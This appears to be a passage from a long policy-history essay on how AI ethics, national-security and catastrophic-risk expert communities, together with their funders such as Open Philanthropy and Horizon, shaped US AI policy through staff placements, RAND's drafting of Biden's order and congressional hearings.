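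The argument requires that extinction talk change what politicians concentrate on, and that this change come at the expense of present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examined these steps separately and found the claim "largely unsupported", because attention to immediate problems had not fallen and in some cases had grown. This is evidence against a simple version of the claim, but attention to present harms could have grown and still be smaller than it would have been without extinction talk.

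An experiment deals with that problem by comparing similar people who have read different things. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in all. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either extinction, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

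Participants then rated the harms. In the first study they rated what AI was capable of causing, in the second they answered separate questions about how likely each harm was and how much impact it would have, and in the third they answered all of these questions. The table gives the change in ratings among people who read about extinction, compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, some of which would be confirmed by chance, so "significant" means that the result survived a correction for this.

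| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

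The headlines about extinction made it seem somewhat more possible. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms was the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants in the third study also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The claim that extinction stories make ordinary readers care less about bias and job losses now looks poorly supported.

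But these results do not show how officials respond. Someone filling in a rating scale can raise every rating at once, while a legislator with one hearing to hold has to choose a subject, and a minister with ten posts to fill has to decide what the new staff should know about. Officials also hear from the same advisers for months, whereas the participants read five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

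Talk of extinction might even increase the total attention governments give to AI risk. A government that appoints its first AI adviser because of the Bletchley Park summit may then have someone who can also ask about hiring software. Testing this would require budgets, staff lists and hearing agendas rather than opinion surveys.

### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) built a strategy on the fact that people can support the same law for different reasons. Stix had coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Maas worked at the same Cambridge centre as Belfield. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where it means that people settle a practical question without resolving the theory behind it. Such an agreement suits cases where the theoretical dispute is unlikely to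 end soon and the practical problem needs an answer sooner.

Stix and Maas supported the strategy with historical examples. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003, which reduced their field to a caricature and, in Stix and Maas's view, lost them a chance to engage politicians. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on common standards for recombinant DNA research. The arms controllers kept to a few concrete goals in public. Stix and Maas argued that if officials see experts quarrelling, they will start to treat the experts as interest groups.

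They proposed four areas for cooperation:

1. Norms for publishing research that others could misuse.
2. International rules on military AI.
3. Protection of public debate from disinformation produced with AI.
4. Limits on systems that let governments or companies manipulate and monitor people.

People can support the same ban on mass surveillance for different reasons. Someone concerned with civil liberties opposes such surveillance because of what it does to people now, while a longtermist may oppose it because a regime with perfect surveillance could keep its values in place forever.

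Stix and Maas acknowledged that such an agreement may collapse when a new question exposes the underlying disagreement, and that ending an argument early may stop both sides from finding a better policy. The worst outcome would be agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything.

Their strategy has had mixed results, doing best where the request was narrow. Bristow and colleagues list joint open letters that called for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models, for limits on deepfakes made without consent, and for legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. The EU did include general-purpose models. UN talks on autonomous weapons had produced no ban when Belfield reviewed them.

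Broad requests have been less successful. The March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause attracted more than 30,000 signatures, and Roytburg and Miller cite that support as common ground. But several ethics researchers attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative risks while companies were already doing harm. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the catastrophic-risk community issued its warnings before it had built a coalition with broad appeal.

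Stix and Maas also warned that while these two groups argued, another epistemic community might organise faster and teach governments to think of AI as an arms race. By January 2026 the Pentagon was writing that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Cooperation between the two groups might not have prevented this, since the strategists had the defence budget behind them and could point to a real Chinese competitor.

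## Who moved into government, and who paid?

Haas expected experts' influence to last once some of them held government jobs. In AI policy, all three communities placed people in government, and so did a fourth, newly arrived group of investors and company executives. Appointments have dates and charities must report their grants, so both are easier to document than the effect of anyone's arguments.

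The last column of the table gives the latest on record about each person or, in Paul Christiano's case, about the institute he joined.

| Person | Came from | Government post | Who paid | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | CSET, founding director | White House technology and security posts, March 2021 to June 2022 | Open Philanthropy had funded CSET | Chief executive of RAND since July 2022 (still there in April 2026) |
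| Ben Buchanan | CSET, head of its cyber and AI project | White House AI adviser, 2021 to 2025 | Georgetown University, which the government reimbursed | Left with the Biden administration |
| Saif Khan | CSET, chip researcher | National Security Council, then Commerce Department, from 2021 | Open Philanthropy had funded CSET | Left by January 2025 |
| Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West | AI Now | AI advisers at the Federal Trade Commission, from 2021 | Unclear | Whittaker became president of the messaging service Signal in 2022; the others run AI Now (2026) |
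| Alondra Nelson | Institute for Advanced Study, sociologist | White House science office, 2021 to 2023 | Government salary | Returned to the Institute |
| Suresh Venkatasubramanian | University computer scientist | White House science office, 2021 to 2022 | Unclear | Professor at Brown University (2023) |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI, and GovAI before that | UK AI Safety Institute, from 2023 | British government | Prime minister's AI adviser from 2025 |
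| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center, founder | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, from April 2024 | US government | The institute, now CAISSI, had no permanent director in November 2026 |
| David Sacks | Craft Ventures, investor | White House AI and crypto "czar", or coordinator, from January 2025 | Kept his place at the firm under ethics waivers | Out of the post by May 2026 |
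| Michael Kratsios | Scale AI, a data company | Director of the White House science office, from 2025 | Government salary | Still in post in October 2026 |
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | AI czar, from October 2026 | Government salary | Holds both posts |

CSET offers the best match between writing done outside government and later government policy. Khan wrote CSET's study of American chip exports to China, and argued for controls on chipmaking equipment, before he joined the National Security Council. Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the chip controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). This is good evidence of influence, but some version of the controls might have come anyway, because the NSCAI had made the same argument and the government had already begun to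 restrict equipment.

Funding crossed the boundaries between the groups. Open Philanthropy, whose main worry about AI was catastrophe, was the biggest funder of the catastrophic-risk community. It also gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the research centre's funding, and CSET alumni helped carry out the strategists' most consequential policy. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had always worked to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe, which puts him in both groups.

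AI ethics researchers went to other offices. Whittaker, Kak and Myers West advised the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. Nelson and Venkatasubramanian worked on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. All five had left these posts by early 2023, two years before President Biden left office. Kak and Myers West now lead the AI Now Institute.

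Safety researchers went mainly to the new institutes that test models. These institutes have lasted longer than most individual appointments. The British institute has operated under three prime ministers, and its American counterpart has continued under two new names since President Trump returned to office.

Most of Biden's other AI staff left government after the 2024 election, although Haas expected only a crisis to dislodge an established expert group. Pirate Wires looked up 35 former Biden officials who had worked on AI and found that most had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies.

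Their replacements came largely from business. Sacks was a venture capitalist, and Sriram Krishnan, who became a White House adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm of the techno-optimist Marc Andreessen. One exception was Dean Ball, a policy analyst who joined the science office in 2025 and left within months. In an interview with Statecraft, Ball discussed how to build influence in an office without formal power.

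People can also influence policy without holding office, which staff directories don't show. Sacks had left his post by May 2026, when he and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, helped talk Trump out of signing an executive order on AI, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

### How a Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, trains people who understand AI or biotechnology and helps them find policy jobs. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he got the idea while hiring for CSET. Applicants who knew the technology were risky to hire because they had no policy experience, and he had few training programmes to send them to.

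For the cohort that starts work in 2027, the process runs as follows, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026):

1. From January to March, fellows take part-time online training in how the government works and how to write for officials.
2. In April and May they decide which agencies, congressional offices or think tanks to approach. Horizon makes introductions and helps with interviews, and each host decides whether to make an offer.
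3. From about the summer they work full time for the host, which directs and supervises them. Horizon pays their salaries and benefits for six months or a year, sometimes with a second term.

Horizon chooses who enters the programme, but neither Horizon nor a donor assigns anyone to an office. The programme offers candidates at no cost to hosts that have been short of technical staff for years. If it tilts policy, it probably does so through Horizon's selection of candidates.

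The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in government. It exists to bring outside specialists into posts that agencies struggle to fill. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan while he was at the White House and the government reimbursed it every month, whereas Horizon, a charity, bears the cost itself.

Federal conflict-of-interest laws bar people who join agencies this way from matters in which they or their usual employer have a financial stake. Critics worry at least as much about a funder's beliefs, which these laws don't cover. Wanting stricter rules for AI does not by itself give a foundation a financial stake. Horizon's own policy is to refuse donors who want to influence particular policy outcomes, and it accepts no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026).

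The programme has grown quickly. Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and another 35 in 2026, according to one of its job advertisements. Fellows have worked in nine Republican and six Democratic offices on Capitol Hill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

Fellows' pay has grown too. In 2023 most earned $105,000, and Zwetsloot explained that paying too much would attract people who wouldn't stay on a government salary. In the 2027 cohort, ordinary fellows will earn $130,000 and senior ones at least $190,000. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes a separate programme for experienced people, who go straight into executive branch work on AI security, with pay of up to $250,000 or more. The general federal pay scale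 stops below $200,000, so an office can now host someone it could not afford to hire. Even so, more than 90 percent of Horizon's alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government.

The original donors of this money are harder to identify. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants received from 2022 to 2024. About 39 percent came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who are also the main funders of Open Philanthropy. Nearly 58 percent came through three charities that manage giving accounts for other people, whom the filings don't identify. Some of that money could come from donors with no interest in effective altruism, or from the same circle.

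### What Politico found, and the replies

Horizon became controversial in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

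Politico also traced links between Open Philanthropy and AI companies. The funder had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit laboratory. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. One of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and the funder's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that a preoccupation with extinction would steer legislators away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench the largest companies, because few others could comply. Venkatasubramanian objected that the influence was "all kind of hidden". He had held a White House post, so his complaint was presumably about disclosure rather than experts entering government.

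Those named denied most of this:

- Mike Levine, for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that it also funded people who did not share its concern about catastrophe. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and so help smaller ones.
- Zwetsloot said Horizon did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. He did not say how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.
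- CSET said it had complete independence over its research and recommendations, and RAND said its rules prevented funders from influencing its analysis.
- Senators' offices said the senators made their own decisions, and Heinrich's added that his fellow always worked under senior staff.

The reply about screening is the weakest. Politico found a document, last updated in August 2022, that said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in "global catastrophic risks". The same document said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so it shows an initial preference but not a test of belief. By late 2023 fellows were working on subjects as varied as technology infrastructure in Africa and auditing AI tools for equity.

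The companies disagreed with one another, so the idea that the network was simply serving them has a problem too. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to license advanced AI, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that licensing "looks like picking winners". Moskovitz promised to give away any return on his Anthropic shares, and in 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving that November.

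The Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon later described a subtler effect in Schreckinger (2023), *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. He said Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond the subject of study, but gave so much money that policy experts who doubted the danger were reluctant to say so publicly. This could happen even if every reply above was true. It is also hard to check, because the people affected would have kept quiet.

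### RAND and the drafting of Biden's order

The grants most closely linked to a government document went to RAND, the research institute that once employed the arms controllers. Matheny took over RAND in July 2022, and Jeff Alstott, who had worked with him in the White House, also joined. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risks in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May.

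On 19 April Alstott emailed members of a network of policy groups a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep the document, and who wrote it, off the public internet. RAND later explained that the document was not yet final. In October, days before Biden signed his executive order on AI, Matheny told staff at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" expected the next week.

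In December Politico reported that RAND personnel had supplied substantial written drafts, mainly for Section 4. That section contained the order's safety provisions and required developers to report on their largest models. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the finding in a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) and demanded a detailed account of RAND's role. He pointed out that all six recommendations in Alstott's Senate testimony of September 2023 had ended up in the order.

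RAND did not deny taking part. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said RAND existed to do research and share it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). A spokesperson described its contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Another told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Both statements can be true, since an institute's staff can draft recommendations without its chief executive.

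Cruz's letter contains mistakes that make the ties look closer than they were. He described about $16 million from Open Philanthropy as money for work on AI risk, though most of it was for biosecurity. He also wrote in September 2024 that Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, but according to VentureBeat, Matheny had left the trust at the end of 2023.

How much RAND's role matters depends on whether it helped officials write up priorities they already had or was the first to recommend the key provisions. An AI researcher drew this distinction for Politico, in a passage quoted by Liberty Nation, calling the first technical assistance and the second an "influence operation". The match between Alstott's testimony and the order can't settle the question, because he testified only about six weeks before Biden signed it. As a former White House colleague of the drafters, he could have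 been describing what they already planned. His April proposal is better evidence because it came earlier, but it called for licensing, while the order only required companies to report.

Staffing records have the same limit elsewhere. They show who had access and sometimes who did the drafting, but they don't show that someone else in the same job would have written something different, because donors tend to support, and officials tend to hire, people who already agree with them. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that the Pentagon had been investing in AI safety long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". A funder's employees don't all think alike either. In the same article, Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, said that the beliefs of effective altruists were not "particularly helpful" to policy.

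Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and in 2025 introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. When the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill, Banks's office did not respond.

### The objection to RAND at NIST

Biden's order gave the job of setting up the AI Safety Institute to NIST, a Commerce Department standards agency that was short of money and staff. On 2 November 2023, three days after Biden signed the order, NIST told House Science Committee staff that it planned to give research grants to two outside groups, without apparent competition. NIST did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December, according to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

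On 14 December the House Science Committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the four leaders of two subcommittees wrote to NIST. They complained that outside groups working on AI safety often gave no evidence for their claims and disagreed on basic definitions, and said they expected NIST to hold grant recipients to the usual scientific standards (Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence*, 2023).

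The letter did not name RAND as a recipient, but a footnote criticised a RAND report on AI and biological weapons for lacking peer review. Two anonymous sources told Politico that RAND was one of the two groups. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions. RAND did not answer Politico's questions.

Members of both parties signed this objection, so partisanship doesn't explain it. The committee oversees NIST, whose business is measurement, and one of Politico's sources said that the existential-risk community had no benchmarks. In Haas's terms, legislators did not accept the community's own tests of validity as enough to justify public funding. Catastrophic-risk researchers could reply that NIST was creating the institute because nobody had good measurements yet. That is a reason to fund the work, but not to award the money without a competition.

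### How the groups' resources compare

Nobody has published full accounts for the three groups. The figures below cover different periods, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Recipient | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $97 million | 2019 to 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Horizon | $30.1 million | 2022 to 2024 | Good Ventures and other donors |
| RAND, for AI and biosecurity | $15.5 million | 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
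| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | 2022 | Open Philanthropy |
| DAIR | $3.7 million | At its launch in 2021 | Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations, Kapor Center |
| CAISSI | $10 million a year | 2026 | US Congress |

The AI ethics researchers seem to be by far the poorest of the three communities. In September 2023 the Algorithmic Justice League, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights, but Raji thought the other side was far better coordinated because its members were "so homogenous in their ideology". Yet catastrophic-risk researchers disagree considerably about causes and remedies. Sharing a funder may make them look more united to outsiders than they are.

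The strategists need foundations less, since Congress paid for their commission and the defence establishment employs many of them. They have also had private help. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid the salaries of staff at Biden's science office. Venkatasubramanian thought Open Philanthropy was using the "same playbook".

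Business outspends all of them when it chooses to. Politico reported that by 2024 IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch were lobbying against the catastrophic-risk agenda. Representative Ted Lieu, who had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI the year before, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. The balance may shift again if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public. Pirate Wires (2026), which is hostile to effective altruism, estimates that this could release more than $100 billion from their employees' charitable pledges.

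CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has very little funding. In 2023 Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in a single grant, more than CAISI gets in a year. Fortune (2026) reported that the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considered the centre underfunded compared with its foreign peers.

### Who does CAISSI answer to?

CAISSI is the most direct product of the catastrophic-risk researchers' demand for public testing, and in 2026 the White House became more involved in running it. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story from The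 Information. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

The Associated Press followed this up on 8 November in a story that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said that CAISSI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

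By then CAISSI was already in a weak position. It had hired a director in April, and the administration fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. CAISSI's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

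Critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the technology industry. Defenders expect a centre closer to the president to get more attention and perhaps more money. The coordination problem may well be real, since CAISSI helps test models before companies release them. The Associated Press found no case of the White House changing a result. But the reports stopped months before the former officials described the new arrangement, so outsiders have no recent findings to check for changes.

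## Who was heard in hearings, forums and summits?

Legislators who cannot read a testing centre's findings depend more on the people who speak to them. In the US Congress, witnesses testify by invitation only. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them, and the chair then usually invites them by formal letter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). A committee can subpoena someone who declines, but most people accept because testifying is a good way to publicise their views.

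The House and Senate both let the minority party call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. The minority rarely has to invoke this rule because the majority usually agrees to invite some of its choices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings*. But the majority picks the subject, and House committees alone decide which testimony is pertinent to it.

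An invitation to testify is a sign that a witness already has influence, because the chair must think them useful or sympathetic. Testifying adds to that influence, since the witness meets the staff, puts arguments on the record and becomes an obvious person to call next time.

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You) covers 755,540 witnesses who testified between 1960 and 2018. Federal officials made up about 25 percent, corporations 9 percent, trade associations 6 percent, and think tanks and universities 8 percent. Committees invited relatively more researchers and officials when they were exploring a subject. Once they had a bill, they turned more to unions and trade associations, which could help them judge its effects and build a case for it.

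In 1995, a new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science. The same study found that the committees that had relied most on Congress's own experts then invited far fewer technical witnesses, perhaps because they no longer had staff who knew whom to ask. The office had been closed for more than 25 years when ChatGPT was released.

### Counting the witnesses

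Nobody seems to have published a count of witnesses across all the AI hearings. *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, covers 28 hearings but deals with lawmakers' language. Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) comes closest and lists 21 witnesses at six Senate Judiciary hearings.

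The table below covers a fixed set of occasions, and its counts depend on these rules:

- Anyone who works for, invests in or represents a company counts as a company witness, whatever they said. This includes trade associations and media firms. A consultant who advises on risk but does not sell AI goes by subject.
- Everyone else goes by their main work. Civil rights and civil liberties groups count with the AI ethics researchers.
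- Someone who fits two groups goes where their employer's work puts them. If that doesn't settle it, they go under "other", along with officials, unions and general academics.

| Occasion | Strategist | Ethics | Catastrophic-risk | Company | Other | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Oversight, May and June 2019 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| Senate Armed Services, April 2023 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
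| Senate Judiciary, May and July 2023 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Schumer's nine forums, autumn 2023 | 12 | 31 | 6 | 72 | 53 | 41% |
| Three hearings, May and June 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 64% |

The company rule most affects people such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who testified in July 2023 about biological weapons and would otherwise count as a catastrophic-risk witness. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, is a similar case. The ethics figure is generous, since about half of the 31 forum guests are civil rights advocates who do not research AI.

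Companies are over-represented by historical standards. Businesses of all kinds supplied about 17 percent of the witnesses in Ban and colleagues' data, or 26 percent if officials from the executive branch and Congress are excluded, compared with 41 percent of the guests at the forums. Part of the difference must come from the subject, because companies build the most capable models and know things about them that nobody else does.

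### The face recognition hearings

The House Oversight Committee heard five witnesses on 22 May 2019, none from a company. Joy Buolamwini, who had led the audit of face analysis software, testified with two legal scholars, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union and a former president of a Black police executives' organisation. She asked Congress to suspend police use of face recognition because the technology's "technical immaturity poses too great a risk", according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). All four witnesses at the next hearing, on 4 June, came from federal agencies.

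Jim Jordan, the senior Republican on the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, opened that second hearing with what he had learned at the first. According to the committee's record, he said that the technology made mistakes and that those mistakes "disproportionately impact African Americans". This is a very clear case of a member repeating a witness's claim, and it crossed party lines.

But Buolamwini was not the first to tell the committee this. Its chairman, Elijah Cummings, opened the May hearing by recalling testimony from 2017 that the technology misidentified women and minorities more often. Jordan also had his own reason to listen, since he had long worried about government surveillance, including phone tracking by the tax authorities. His version of the claim lost some detail, because the error rates Buolamwini quoted were for software that guesses a person's sex, while he was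 talking about software that identifies people.

In January 2020 the committee held a third hearing, where the AI Now Institute and a security trade association testified. The new chair, Carolyn Maloney, promised legislation in the "very near future", according to Patterson's *House Oversight Exploring Facial Recognition Legislation*. That June several Democrats, including the committee member Ayanna Pressley, introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition until Congress authorised it. The ethics researchers' claim got as far as this bill, which Congress did not pass.

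### Two Senate committees in 2023

On 19 April 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee heard from Jason Matheny of RAND and from executives of two defence technology companies, Palantir and Shift5. The Future of Life Institute had published its pause letter the month before. Senator Mike Rounds thought that pausing while competitors moved ahead was the greater risk, and the witnesses didn't think a pause would work. Rounds appears to have already held this view, so the hearing probably did more to confirm it than to form it.

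The Senate Judiciary hearings were more favorable to catastrophic-risk researchers. On 16 May, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified with Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In July, Amodei appeared with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the pause letter. None of the six witnesses was an AI ethics researcher or a strategist.

Eight more hearings and three Senate briefings followed Altman's appearance, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation*. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute attributed the friendly mood partly to a private dinner Altman had given for lawmakers. She also objected to the idea that AI was too difficult for Congress to understand, because she thought it shifted responsibility from elected officials to the industry.

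Leach argues that senators picked up the industry's ideas in these hearings, and the best example concerns AI's benefits. In May, Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer and deal with climate change, but that current systems could not. In July the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the qualification about current systems.

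In another example, Leach pairs an Nvidia executive's remark that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image. But Booker said it in May and the executive in September, so the senator cannot have got it from him. Leach also describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. The paper's text counts ten of sixteen as industry, while its appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels eight only as technology industry and three more as partly so, including Bengio, a university professor.

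Catastrophic-risk researchers had mixed success with Blumenthal. He said that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, close to what Bengio and Russell feared. Yet he told the July hearing that he didn't think a pause would happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush. He preferred regulating development to stopping it. In September 2025 he and Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models for risks including loss of control. The witnesses had raised that last risk, but the bill came after two years of other advice.

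### Schumer's forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. From September to December 2023, he and three colleagues, Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums". Only these four could ask questions, according to MeriTalk. Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent".

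The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's official guest lists for the AI Insight Forums have 174 entries. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests because it left out nine names from the first forum, apparently colleagues who came with the main speakers. Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), which followed the series as it happened, found that 44 of the first 108 attendees (41 percent) came from industry.

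The forums varied widely around that average. Nineteen of the 31 guests at the first forum came from companies, among them Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Five union leaders and four company executives came to the forum on work. At the forum on high-impact uses, such as lending and policing, 7 of the 16 guests were from the ethics group, but all 16 had to share two hours. Guest counts also do not measure speaking time. Several attendees told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a face recognition company, got a notable amount of it. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity specialist, did not get a second chance to speak about discrimination by banks.

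It also doesn't show who was listening. More than 65 senators attended the first forum, which had no guest from the catastrophic-risk group. Four of the group's six guests in the series attended the eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios", where Miller lists only two senators besides the hosts.

Schumer opened that forum by giving each of the 17 guests thirty seconds or less to state their "p(doom)", the probability that very advanced AI ends in disaster. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a double-digit figure but didn't care much about the exact number, since all the likely ones were "unacceptably high in my view". Several guests said zero. Russell, who is not a neutral observer because he has campaigned for a pause, noticed that they were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. He rejected the question because the future depends on what people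 decide, so he said it makes no sense to forecast it like the weather.

The ninth forum, on national security, was the most one-sided. Ten of its 21 guests came from companies and seven were strategists. Schumer mentioned China or Chinese investors eight times in about 450 words of opening remarks, then directed his first questions to Eric Schmidt. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official who co-founded the think tank CNAS, described the task as "scaling with speed" while acting responsibly. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union warned that security agencies were racing ahead without enforceable safeguards for civil rights. Matthew Biggs, a union president, objected to spending billions of dollars on unproven technology.

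Repeat invitations followed a similar pattern. Of the five people who appear on the lists twice, four represented strategists or military suppliers: Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project, Alex Karp of Palantir, and Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association. The fifth was Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the union federation.

### What the senators took from the forums

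In May 2024 the four senators published a "roadmap" that asked committees to write laws. It drew most on the strategists' claims, adopting the National Security Commission on AI's target of spending at least $32 billion a year on civilian AI research. Every guest at the second forum had supported spending at the commission's recommended levels, including the investor Marc Andreessen, the president of the NAACP and Max Tegmark, who had helped to write the pause letter. The shared figure is good evidence of the commission's influence, but this was also the easiest idea to accept, because nobody at the forum had to give anything up.

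To address the catastrophic-risk researchers' concerns, the senators proposed rules based on what a model can do. They asked committees to work out when governments should require tests before release, and to estimate how likely artificial general intelligence was and how large its risks would be. The senators took the subject seriously, but they treated the danger as something to forecast, an approach Russell had rejected.

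The senators used their most cautious wording for the ethics researchers' concerns. They said that existing civil rights law should apply to AI, acknowledged that "some have concerns" about disparate impact, and encouraged committees to explore how AI might affect some groups differently. They were firmer on a ban on social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour, but they justified this civil liberties proposal with a strategist's argument, the contrast with the Chinese Communist Party.

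Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group whose president had attended the forum on privacy, said the roadmap played down important public interest values or left them out. Others were harsher, as the title *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) suggests. IBM's chief executive, however, praised the roadmap.

### Hearings since 2025

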